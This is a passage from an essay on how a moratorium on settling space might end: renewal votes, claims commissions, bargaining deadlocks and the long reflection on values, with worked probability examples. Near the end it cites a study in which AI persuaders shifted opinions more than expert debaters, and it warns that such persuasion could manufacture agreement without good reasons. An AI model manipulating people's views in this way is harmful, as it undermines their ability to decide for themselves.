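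The law lapsed on that day. States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) calls this the first missed deadline in nearly two decades, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the law lapsed briefly in 2024, when the Senate voted just after midnight.

Even then the surveillance continued, because a court had approved the programme in March for another 12 months. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives 17 March 2027 as the end of that approval. It also cites testimony in November by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. The drafters of a moratorium would have to prevent a similar outcome. If the enforcer intercepted probes under yearly orders that were not tied to the treaty, it could go on intercepting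 them after the treaty expired.

The dispute about renewing Section 702 also shows how people can change a reversion point on purpose. Senator Mark Warner said in November that the only way to renew the law that year was to attach it to a larger bill. Reform groups objected that attaching it to the annual defence bill would force lawmakers to choose between passing that bill and ending warrantless searches of Americans' data. A lawmaker who would be content without the surveillance law might vote for it rather than lose the defence bill. Supporters of a ban on expansion could do the same by attaching its renewal to a treaty that everyone needs, such as one governing trade within the solar system.

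Seabed mining offers an example of a deadline for writing rules. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for permission to mine can ask the authority's council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must consider the application anyway, and lawyers disagree about whether it could refuse provisional approval. The Pacific island state of Nauru made the request in 2021, and the two years ran out in July 2023 before the council finished the rules. No application was pending, so the missed deadline did not lead to any mining.

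The deadline passed without an agreement, and the clause had let a state that wanted mining to begin choose the timing. A similar clause in a moratorium would let the party most prepared to launch start the countdown when its lead was greatest. The other parties would then have two years to agree among themselves, while their bargaining position worsened each month.

### How long a renewable ban would last

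Suppose the parties choose 20-year terms and can renew the ban as often as they like, and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, whatever happened before. The expected number of terms is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, so the ban lasts 200 years on average. It has a 10 per cent chance of ending after its first term, is more likely than not to have ended by year 140, and has about a 7 per cent chance of lasting more than 500 years.

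If each year carries a 0.1 per cent risk that somebody breaks the ban, the chance of a breach within 200 years is about 18 per cent. A drafter who takes that risk seriously should worry about a long series of renewals, even if each vote to renew is sensible.

The bigger worry is that the chance of renewal may rise above 90 per cent over time. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency every year and now does so routinely. If the same happened to the moratorium, the chance of ending it might start at 10 per cent and halve at each renewal as officials got used to voting to renew. The ban would then have an 81 per cent chance of never ending, even though the parties would vote on it every 20 years.

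Uncertainty about the parties' attitudes can have a similar effect. Suppose the parties are equally likely to renew 80 per cent of the time or to renew always. The first renewal still has a 90 per cent chance of passing, but the ban has only a 50 per cent chance of lasting for ever. After five renewals in a row, an observer should raise the estimated chance of a permanent ban to about 75 per cent.

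The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) for the routine renewal of emergency powers that governments take after terrorist attacks. Under his plan, a simple majority of the legislature could extend an emergency for two or three months. The next extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Each increase would let a smaller minority stop the emergency from becoming normal, and the government would know from the start that its powers were unlikely to last.

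To extend the renewal illustration to these majorities, suppose that support for the moratorium at each vote is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 95 per cent. The chance of renewal is then 90 per cent if a simple majority is enough, as before. It drops to 70 per cent if renewal requires a 60 per cent majority, to 50 per cent if it requires 70 per cent, and to 30 per cent if it requires 80 per cent. The average length of the ban falls from 200 years to about 60.

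| Years since the ban began | Chance it has been renewed past that point, simple majority each time | Chance with rising majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 40 | 81 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 60 | 73 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 80 | 66 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 100 | 59 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 200 | 35 per cent | less than 0.01 per cent |

These figures assume that support is drawn afresh at every vote. If support instead stayed at 75 per cent, the ban would be renewed three times and end after 80 years, while at 85 per cent it would never end. Raising the required majority therefore protects a large minority that wants to leave, but not a small one.

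Higher voting thresholds for renewal also make the ban easier to sabotage. In a treaty among a hundred states, 50 must withhold their votes to defeat a renewal that needs a simple majority, but only 21 to defeat one that needs 80 per cent. A party with the best launchers could win over 21 states by promising them a share of what it seized. When a state of emergency ends under Ackerman's rule, the country returns to its ordinary laws, but a moratorium that ends without an allocation may be followed by a race. The rule is much safer for a ban if a workable fallback takes effect when the ban lapses.

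The parties could create some of the same pressure, while keeping the moratorium in force by default, by gradually lowering the majority needed to adopt an allocation. The threshold might start at 80 per cent and fall by ten points every 20 years until it reached a simple majority. Opponents of expansion would gradually lose their power to block a settlement, and nobody could launch merely because the talks had failed. But a coalition with 55 per cent of the votes would have a reason to reject compromise for 60 years, after which it could impose the allocation it preferred.

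## Ending it when competing claims are settled

A moratorium with a fixed end date can expire while every claim is still in dispute. The drafters could instead have it end only when the parties have adopted an allocation, which fits its purpose better. But people can disagree about whether a dispute is over, and a party that dislikes the result has a strong reason to say it isn't.

### What counts as settled

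Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed to the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the episode as a warning against dividing space too early. The negotiators had no maps, and Europeans did not yet agree that Columbus had found a new continent. The treaty is also a useful test case because it lacked nearly everything that makes a settlement last.

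Most of the claimants had no hearing. Spain and Portugal drew their line without consulting the people who lived in the Americas or the other European monarchies, and France and England ignored it. Under a moratorium, a hearing would mean that each claimant is notified, can file a claim and gets a reasoned answer. It can't require every claimant's consent, because that would give each of them a veto. Even a hearing would take some effort to arrange. According to *Influencing United Nations space governance*, people from the developed world are heavily overrepresented in decisions about space, while most members of future generations will be born elsewhere.

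The two crowns also did not fully define the line between their claims. They put it 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, when nobody could measure longitude reliably at sea, and did not say where it ran on the far side of the globe. They quarrelled over the Moluccas, the spice islands of what is now Indonesia, until Portugal paid Spain to drop its claim in 1529.

An allocation of space could assign shares, regions or rules of use. A one per cent share of the reachable galaxies means little without a catalogue of them and a rule for galaxies that become unreachable before anyone sets out. A region needs a boundary that still makes sense after its stars have moved. One model for rules of use is the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023), which proposes a register where operators state the location, timeline and type of their work on a celestial body, and a United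 Nations process for resolving competing claims. That would suit a lunar mine, which closes when the ore runs out, but a settlement that copies itself has no end date, so its right to use a star would soon be hard to distinguish from ownership.

A settlement must also be final. Spain and Portugal abandoned their line in 1750, after Portuguese settlers had moved far west of it. The parties to a moratorium could leave many matters open to later votes, such as a tax on interstellar trade that they revise every decade, but not the matters that a launch makes irreversible. They could hardly reassign a galaxy after its owner's probes had spent two million years getting there.

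Lastly, somebody must be able to enforce the result. As Forethought points out, distance makes it very hard to punish a seizure after the fact, so the means of enforcement would have to exist before departure. *On owning galaxies* doubts that today's property rights would survive superintelligence at all, and attributes the belief that they would to a lack of imagination. This is a strong objection to anyone who expects to exchange company shares for moons. It has less force against a treaty enforced by the most powerful AI systems, although such a treaty would depend far more on those systems than on its text.

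### Claimants who cannot file

Future people are among those with the most at stake, but they cannot appear at a hearing. Dividing some 20 billion reachable galaxies among 8 billion people would give each person 2.5, and everyone born after the cut-off would depend on inheritance or charity. The parties could appoint a trustee to argue for future people, or reserve some resources for them. But a trustee would not know how many people she represented, and if each newborn received a share, a country could enlarge its holdings by raising its birth rate.

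Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people with interests of their own, make it much harder to count claimants. If every mind had an equal claim, one person in a world of eight billion could take a ninth of everything by making a billion copies of herself. In the comments on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong essay criticising one published plan for dividing the cosmos, a reader warns that cloning would easily break such an allocation process. The essay's author replies that the rules could count all clones as one claimant. That rule would remove the reason to copy, but a billion clones would still get a single share even if they had lived apart for a thousand years and no longer agreed about anything.

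The treaty could instead count only the digital minds that existed on a set date, although the parties would have to decide which systems qualify. They wouldn't need to solve the problem of consciousness first. The law already lets companies own property, make contracts and sue, and a state could give AI systems the same powers on practical grounds.

Aliens might have the best claim of all to the galaxies they live in. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom says the observable universe is large enough that it may contain other civilisations, though he thinks this is far from certain and arguably not even likely. Waiting to hear from them would be hopeless in most cases, because a reply to a signal sent today can return only from galaxies within half of Ord's 16.5-billion-light-year radius, or an eighth of the volume.

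If the moratorium could end only after every possible claimant had appeared, it would never end. The treaty could instead require that someone has argued for the absent claimants under agreed rules, and make the allocation binding only between those who took part. Ownership of a galaxy would then hold against other people from Earth, but not against anyone already living in that galaxy.

### The plan in AI 2040

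In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. A supplement, the "Space Governance Plan," describes how to govern space, and the group labels it speculative analysis.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), space would be divided after superintelligent AI systems had solved whatever philosophical problems have solutions. The systems would then help human governments plan a future among the stars. The date of 2040 was chosen for the story's convenience. If the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, the post's author would let them take that long, and any allocation of space would have to wait too.

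The LessWrong essay describes a plan to give people claims to space resources, which they could trade for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The resources could all be distributed at once, or possibly in stages, with a tenth at the start, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium, and so on. Distributing all the claims at once would settle ownership that day, at least legally. If they were distributed in stages, the moratorium would also have to end in stages, as ownership of each tenth was settled.

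The later releases could come very late. If, for example, each release after the first century came ten times later than the one before, the tenth would come 10 billion years from now. By Ord's estimate, 80 per cent of today's reachable galaxies will be out of reach by then. If every tenth lost galaxies at the same rate, the schedule would lose about 10 per cent of the resources, nearly all from the last two releases. Releasing the most distant galaxies first would avoid almost all of this loss.

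Trading might reopen the dispute over ownership even after every claim had an owner. The essay compares tradable claims to the vouchers that Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The essay proposes forbidding any sale, lease or mortgage of a person's share. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* doubts that mass selling could happen, because each claim would be worth about a ten-billionth of everything in reach, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If people did sell whole galaxies for the price of a car, a later government might well declare the sales unfair and try to reverse them.

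The rules of use might also remain unsettled after the shares were final. The scenario prohibits slavery and torture everywhere, but according to another comment, the supplement concedes that advanced AI might need to reflect for some time before anyone could define those terms exactly. A drafter would have to decide whether launches could begin in the meantime.

According to the LessWrong essay, the plan also acknowledges that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing risk. Bargaining theory suggests that they might then fail to agree at all.

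### Why agreement may never come

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and each round of delay multiplies its value to them by δ, a number slightly below 1. Let *x* be the share that the proposer can secure. A party that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and secures *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The current proposer must therefore offer δ*x* and keeps 1 − δ*x*. Since that remainder is also *x*,

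*x* = 1/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 per cent. As δ approaches 1, the division approaches equality.

In this model even very patient parties agree in the first round, because each knows exactly what the other loses by waiting. Their patience affects only the terms. If offers follow each other quickly, a party that discounts the future at 0.1 per cent a year gets ten-elevenths of the prize against a rival that discounts it at 1 per cent. Real negotiators don't know each other's patience, so each has a motive to refuse good offers to seem patient. Only the loss from delay discourages this, and under a moratorium that loss can be tiny.

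James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows how such standoffs arise between states, which must first bargain over a deal and then enforce it. He agrees with earlier theorists that states have more reason to keep their promises when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. But he adds that a long future also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. He finds support in trade and arms control talks, where damaging standoffs are common.

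The length of the deal matters for the same reason. Suppose a party loses 40 units for each year of deadlock, and better terms would bring it an extra 20 units in each year of the deal. The better terms are worth at most five years of waiting if the deal lasts 10 years, and at most 500 if it lasts 1,000. An enforcer that never fails makes the allocation last longer and therefore harder to agree on.

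A simple war of attrition, in which each side holds out until one gives in, shows how long the deadlock might last. Suppose each of two parties demands 60 per cent of the galaxies and offers the other 40. By holding out for another year, a party loses a little of the value of the 40 per cent it could have accepted, but gains 20 percentage points if its rival gives in first. The loss and the expected gain are equal when each party's yearly chance of giving in is twice the discount rate, so the deadlock lasts on average 1 divided by four times the discount rate. The table also shows the longest wait that would be worthwhile for a party to raise its share from 50 to 51 per cent, which is easier to work out. All the figures are illustrative.

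| Value lost by each year of delay | Longest wait worth making for one extra percentage point | Average length of the deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 years | 25 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 20 years | 250 years |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 years | 250,000 years |
| 1 in 5 billion (Ord's rate) | 100 million years | over a billion years |

No government is as patient as the last row implies, and voters who want to see other stars in their own lifetimes would press for a deal. But a party that cared equally about all future generations would be the worst to bargain against. AI systems could also make governments more patient, because they could carry out instructions for centuries without tiring or being voted out.

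They might also make bargaining easier. *Introducing Plan A* describes AI systems that settle their principals' conflicts through economic bargaining too complex for people to follow. If those systems could prove to one another what their principals wanted and how long they would wait, the talks would be closer to Rubinstein's model, in which nobody gains by bluffing. One of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project is less optimistic about a related case. He imagines a world in 2040 that has stopped AI development and is negotiating over how to restart it, in drawn-out talks that seem as if they will never reach agreement, while a covert project moves closer to superintelligence.

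Letting people leave before a deal exists would not safely break the deadlock either. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle beyond Earth independently, agreement among all of humanity could become much harder.

### What claims commissions have managed

A commission can decide claims without waiting for the claimants to agree. Congress created the Indian Claims Commission in 1946 to hear Native American tribes' claims against the United States, many of them over land. Tribes had five years to file claims that predated the commission, and lost any they had not filed by August 1951. Congress planned for the commission to last 10 years but extended it several times. When it closed in 1978, its unfinished cases went to a court.

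The commission could award money but could not return land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills of South Dakota, in a dispute that had passed through the commission. The case is legally closed, but the Sioux have refused the money ever since and still claim the hills. The same could happen if a moratorium ended by paying some parties to give up galaxies they had never agreed to sell.

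The parties to a treaty can also relax its deadlines for filing claims. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may have rights to the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore if its continental shelf extends that far. It has 10 years from joining the convention to submit its evidence to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a body of 21 scientific experts. In 2001 the member states decided that the 10 years would run from May 1999 for states that had joined early. In 2008 they agreed that a state could meet the deadline by submitting preliminary information and a planned date for the full submission.

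Accepting placeholder claims was a reasonable concession to poor countries that could not afford seabed surveys, but it would be dangerous in a moratorium. If the ban ended only after the deciding body had ruled on every claim, a party opposed to expansion could prolong the ban by filing a few pages and promising the rest later. The drafters could allow placeholders but let them expire, or end the ban once the body had decided claims to, say, 95 per cent of the resources.

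The continental-shelf commission also avoids the hardest cases. It does not settle boundaries between neighbours, and it normally considers a disputed area only if all the states in the dispute consent. The limits a state sets based on the commission's recommendations are final and binding, but mainly where nobody objected. The United States has never joined the convention, and in 2023 it announced the limits of its own shelf without the commission's approval.

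The United Nations Compensation Commission, which the Security Council set up in 1991 to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, did finish its work. It received about 2.7 million claims for some $352 billion and awarded about $52 billion. Governments filed for their citizens, and international agencies filed for people who had no government to do it, including many Palestinians. The commission finished deciding claims in 2005, Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, and the commission closed later that year.

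The UN Compensation Commission had several advantages that a commission for the galaxies would lack. The Security Council had already held Iraq liable, so the commissioners had to decide only who had lost how much. Iraqi oil revenue provided the money, so one claimant's award did not have to come out of another's. One of its methods would still work well for the galaxies. It paid fixed sums to people who had fled Iraq or Kuwait, instead of calculating each person's loss. A commission for the galaxies would likewise avoid billions of hearings if it gave every person an equal share.

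An end clause also has to allow for delays like the 17 years between the last decision and the last payment. A galaxy's new owner might not take possession for millions of years. If "settled" meant that every owner had arrived, the ban would forbid the journeys needed to end it. "Settled" therefore has to mean that the decisions are final and that there is a way to carry them out.

### Freezing the claims instead

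The parties to the Antarctic Treaty chose not to settle their claims. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap. Under Article IV of the 1959 treaty, no state gives up its claim by joining, no activity while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. The dispute is no closer to being settled than it was in 1959, but it has done little harm.

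A freeze on claims does not stop states from trying to strengthen them. In 1978 a baby was born at an Argentine base on the Antarctic Peninsula, after Argentina had flown his pregnant mother there. Under Article IV, the birth adds nothing to Argentina's territorial claim. A similar clause in a moratorium would state that building solar collectors, mapping a star or sending a scientific craft past it adds nothing to anyone's claim. This would remove one reason to hurry, though a party with more collectors could still launch more probes on the day the ban ended.

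Freezing the competing claims could therefore keep the moratorium in place, but the claims would still have to be settled to end it. Antarctic research stations can operate under unresolved claims because they use up almost nothing and their owners can remove them. A self-copying settlement would consume the disputed star system and defend it. If launches began while the claims were still frozen, the first occupant would control the system and its resources, and might never need legal title.

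### Settling part of the dispute

Complete agreement may be impossible, so the drafters could let the ban end when the parties have settled enough. They might fix the size of each party's share without deciding which regions it includes. The parties would then argue over location, since a nearby galaxy would bring benefits sooner and with less risk than a distant one. A lottery could settle that dispute for most of the universe. A party entitled to one per cent would draw about 200 million galaxies, so luck would average out almost completely. But random allocation would thoroughly mix the parties' holdings, leaving each party with rivals on all sides. The Milky Way would remain the hardest galaxy to divide because all the parties already live there.

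The parties could instead assign regions first and agree on the rules of use later. They would then have to negotiate rules on torture, slavery and the treatment of digital minds with owners who saw each rule as an intrusion on their property. Agreeing on the rules first looks safer, because nobody yet knows whose territory they will restrict.

Adopting shared principles should not end a ban, because principles alone would settle very little. The Moon Treaty of 1979 provides for a future regime for lunar resources, with aims that include rational management and "an equitable sharing" of the benefits. As O'Brien notes in *Beyond UNISPACE*, the treaty mandates no specific regulations and leaves states to create them as the need arises. No such regime exists, and the major space powers have not joined the treaty. Parties that define "equitable" differently can all sign such a text in good faith.

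They might also open a fraction of the resources and reserve the rest. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes using no more than one-eighth of the solar system, and argues for agreeing on this limit before vested interests form. The limit is low because exponential growth is fast. An economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year doubles in about 20 years, so once it had used an eighth of its resources, it would use the rest in three more doublings, or about 60 years.

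Between galaxies, travel time would slow this down. A sphere with an eighth of the volume has half the radius, so, ignoring the expansion of space, settlers who had filled it would need about as long again to fill the rest. They would have billions of years' warning. The parties would still have to agree on who could use the first eighth and who could open the reserve, and whoever held the first eighth would be by far the strongest party when it came time to decide about the reserve.

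The LessWrong essay proposes limiting the first allocation by distance. The parties would assign everything within 1,000 light years now, and a later contest or civic process would assign each further shell of the same thickness. The first sphere holds less than one part in 10²¹ of the reachable volume, so this would leave practically everything undecided. Half of the reachable volume lies more than 13 billion light years away. The outermost galaxies are also the first to become unreachable, so probes to them would have to leave long before those galaxies were assigned.

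Probes could leave for distant galaxies before anyone had decided who would own those galaxies. The decision could follow by radio, since a radio signal slowly gains on a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed. For a galaxy a billion light years away, and again ignoring the expansion of space, the parties could take about 10 million years to choose an owner and still reach the probe before it arrived. They would first have to agree on whose signals would control the probes, and the party that controlled the transmitter might name itself the owner.

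## Ending it when deliberation is complete

The parties could keep the ban in force until humanity has finished a long reflection on its values, instead of lifting it once they agree on who gets which galaxies. They could reach that agreement without having thought much about what anyone should do there. Advocates of a long reflection have said a good deal about how long it might take, but much less about how anyone would know it was over.

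### What would count as finished

MacAskill described the idea in a January 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, reprinted in part in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, while nobody settled the stars. MacAskill compared this to a person thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of it as seven hours is of an 80-year life.

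Other estimates soon followed, and the EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists several. MacAskill suggested a million years in another interview that September. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and asked whether humanity needs such a period at all. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, wrote of thousands or millions. In his 2020 book, Ord proposed centuries or more, and longer for a decision about settling other galaxies.

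MacAskill's figures reflect how much time humanity has available, and Ord compares his to the Renaissance, which spanned several centuries. None of these figures is based on an estimate of how hard the questions are, so a treaty that used one would set a fixed end date.

What each writer would accept as an answer matters more for an end clause. In 2018, MacAskill hoped for a goal that people with very different values could all support, but he would have accepted a compromise if some disagreements never went away. A reader of Dai's essay suggested that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy, while resolving them fully might be impossible.

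Ord comes closest to a rule. He would like a final answer eventually, but would let people act sooner if they were "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aim before each potentially irreversible step. According to a review of Ord's book, humanity could at least work out how much certainty or consensus is enough. The deliberators would then have to choose their own stopping rule, and they would also need a way to decide when that choice was settled.

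More recent versions of the long reflection do not include a test for when deliberation is complete. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one form of "viatopia", a state in which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Viatopia would be a good state to deliberate from, but a society could stay in it indefinitely. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, argues that anyone who doubts the value of more reflection should favour less of it, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. That argument may be sound today, but somebody could still make it after a thousand years of reflection.

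The deliberators might also conclude that nobody should settle space. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, discusses the hope that if descendants decide that preventing suffering matters most, they can choose not to settle space, or to do so only with great care. If the treaty ended the ban as soon as deliberation was complete, it could legalise launches just after humanity had decided against them. The clause should therefore let the deliberators replace the ban with whatever rule they choose.

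### Agreement, and agreement that lasts

Agreement would be the most natural sign that deliberation had finished. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that most people probably won't converge on the right values, even under good conditions. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires may want very different worlds. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow large as they reflect more.

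According to the essay, if there are objective moral facts, careful thinkers might all discover them, but the truth might seem so alien that most people would decline to act on it or prefer not to learn it. If there are no such facts, little would lead people with different starting points to agree. Even two people who came to believe in maximising happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently.

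In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that genuine values can be incompatible. Stocker's examples are the Classical and Christian ideals, which remain unreconciled after two thousand years of shared history. MacAskill was more hopeful in 2018. He expected well-informed people with vast amounts of time to converge if there was a correct answer, and said that if they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that one existed. A failure to converge might therefore be an important discovery, but if the ban could end only on convergence, it would stay in force for ever.

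Requiring unanimity to end the moratorium would give every group a veto, while a lower threshold, such as 90 per cent, would encourage pressure on dissenters. Forethought's essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which renounced polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure can change what people say and eventually what they believe, and an opinion survey cannot show whether people changed their views because of pressure or a good argument.

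The treaty could also require the agreement to last. In another interview, Ord said that the reflection should aim for a lasting consensus, one that people in a thousand years would be expected to share. A treaty rule based on this idea might end the ban once the prevailing view has gone unchanged for a set number of years.

The choice of period makes an enormous difference. Suppose that every year there is a 2 per cent chance that a new argument overturns the prevailing view. If *s* is the chance of a quiet year, here 0.98, the average wait for *n* quiet years in a row is

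(1 − *s*ⁿ)/((1 − *s*)*s*ⁿ).

This comes to about 87 years for a period of 50 quiet years, and about 1.2 million years for a period of 500.

Even if views have held for a long time, that is weak evidence that they will hold for as long as settlers would live with the decision. Suppose an observer knows only that views have held for *n* years, and assumes that the yearly chance of change is constant, with every value equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that they will hold for another *m* years. After 1,000 years without change, the chance of another 1,000 is about one half, and the chance that views hold throughout a 2.5-million-year journey to Andromeda is about 1 in 2,500.

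Both sides could manipulate such a clock. Opponents of expansion could restart it by changing their position every few decades, or by pretending to. People content with the prevailing view could suppress new arguments until the time ran out.

### A finished procedure, or a good enough bargain

A procedure with a definite last step is easier to complete than an argument. The treaty might provide for 50 years of research, then hearings for every moral and religious tradition, then a vote. The ban would end after the vote, even if people still disagreed.

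The choice of procedure would affect the result. According to Forethought, a majority may ban things it does not value but a minority values highly, and people may vote to show loyalty to a group. A process that gives people what they want can also produce a very different outcome from one that pools their best guesses about what is right. Parties that could predict which procedure favoured them would fight over the design of the procedure before the deliberation began. They could also complete every step without much thought, for example by holding hearings that nobody listens to. Inspectors could check the quality of the deliberation, but the end of the ban would then depend on their judgment.

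The quickest procedure would be to ask a superintelligent AI what is right and tell it to act on the answer. MacAskill called this "quite a reckless thing to do" in 2018, although he is sympathetic to the idea of objective moral facts. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over very gradually.

Alternatively, deliberation could stop once people knew enough about their own values to make a fair trade. Forethought considers partial agreement followed by trade the most likely route to a very good future, if only a narrow range of futures would be very good. For example, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want the most total wellbeing, take every other galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers groups as small as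 one person in a million, and even a group that small would get 20,000 galaxies if the reachable universe were divided equally among people.

This rule resembles an allocation of claims, but the parties would bargain only after reflecting on what they wanted. If they traded too early, a group might give up its distant galaxies and later conclude that those mattered most. But a long reflection could make compromise harder. According to the essay, people who are already very rich may want ever more resources, while poorer people might be satisfied with a modest amount. Groups with similar values can also have little to trade. Two groups that want to fill the same worlds with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

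Threats are the most dangerous way to game this rule. A party that cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a party that did care gave up its resources. The resulting deal would look like agreement, and the ban would end. According to the essay, a legal system able to prevent such threats might not be stable and acceptable to everyone. To get compensation for giving up a region, a party could also pretend to hold it sacred.

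### When more thought is not worth the wait

Ord's test leaves open how confident people need to be. The theory of optimal stopping answers this by comparing the value of acting now with the value of learning more first. Let *V* be the expected value of launching under the best current plan, and let *c* be the fraction of that value lost by waiting for one more period. If *W* is the value of the situation when people choose as well as possible between launching and waiting, then

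*W* = max{*V*, (1 − *c*)E[*W*′]}.

Here *W*′ is the value of the situation one period later, and E is the average over everything people might learn in that time. They should launch once *V* is at least as large as the second term.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the current plan contains a moral error that would halve the value of the future. If the error exists, each century of reflection has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, after which people correct the plan and launch. Each century of waiting reduces the future's value by one per cent, which is roughly what the earlier illustration of breaches implied.

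If a future without the error is worth 1 and a future with it is worth 0.5, a 50 per cent chance of error makes launching at once worth 0.75 on average. Another century of thought would reduce that chance to 40 per cent and raise the average to 0.80. Subtracting the one per cent loss from waiting leaves 0.792, which is still more than 0.75, so people should wait.

If they find nothing, they should become more confident in the plan. The chance *q* that it contains an undiscovered error falls to 44 per cent after one century and 9.7 per cent after ten. Waiting another century is worthwhile as long as

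0.99(1 − 0.4*q*) > 1 − 0.5*q*,

which is true when *q* is above about 9.6 per cent. People should therefore reflect for an eleventh century, after which *q* is 7.9 per cent, and then launch. Following this rule makes the future worth about 0.91 on average, compared with 0.75 for launching immediately.

The table shows the longest worthwhile reflection under other assumptions. In each case the reflection would end sooner if people found the error.

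| Value lost by each century of waiting | A century has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the error | A century has a 2 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 200 years | launch at once |
| 1 per cent | 1,100 years | launch at once |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,100 years | 11,200 years |
| 2 parts in 100 million (Ord's rate) | 7,000 years | 65,000 years |

Even if the only loss from waiting is that galaxies recede out of reach, deliberation ends within tens of thousands of years, because people are less likely to learn anything new with each further century. If waiting loses more than that and progress is slow, deliberation is not worth starting.

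The example assumes only one possible error, but finding one might suggest that the plan contained others, so *q* could rise. The rule would then have to cover more than the next century, or people might stop deliberating too early.

The parties would also have to agree on the numbers, which they could manipulate. A party eager to launch could build so many launchers that a breach became likely, making it riskier to wait until the rule required everyone to stop waiting. An opponent of expansion could insist that undiscovered errors were almost certain, and nobody could prove otherwise. Professional deliberators might also be biased. MacAskill admits that it can seem self-serving for a moral philosopher to call moral philosophy incredibly important. Stocker asks why people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. If they valued philosophy for its own sake,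 they might count another century of it as a benefit.

### Reflection at machine speed

AI could greatly reduce the calendar time needed. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might eventually make more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Suppose that in the worked example AI systems did a century's worth of thinking every year, while the yearly loss from waiting stayed at about 0.01 per cent. The best time to stop would then be after 31 years, when 31 centuries' worth of thinking had been done. People would get nearly three times as much reflection as they would without AI, and launch more than a thousand years sooner.

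But people might not be able to keep up with the AI systems. Forethought points out that someone who would be convinced by an argument after millions of years of reflection may not be convinced by it in a short conversation, and compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. The AI systems might finish deliberating long before the people making the decision understood the reasons for it. Those people would then have to trust the systems or continue at their own pace.

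A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* doubts that the AI systems now being built can reason as generally as people, and so expects reflection to run at human speed. Even if that is right, later systems might make reflection faster. The reader also argues that long chains of reasoning accumulate mistakes unless people check them against the world, and this objection is harder to answer. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake, and a chain of 1,000 steps has a chance of less than 0.01 per cent. Several AI systems could check one another's work, but they might miss the same mistakes if they had similar training.

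Persuasive AI could also produce agreement that has little to do with good reasons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

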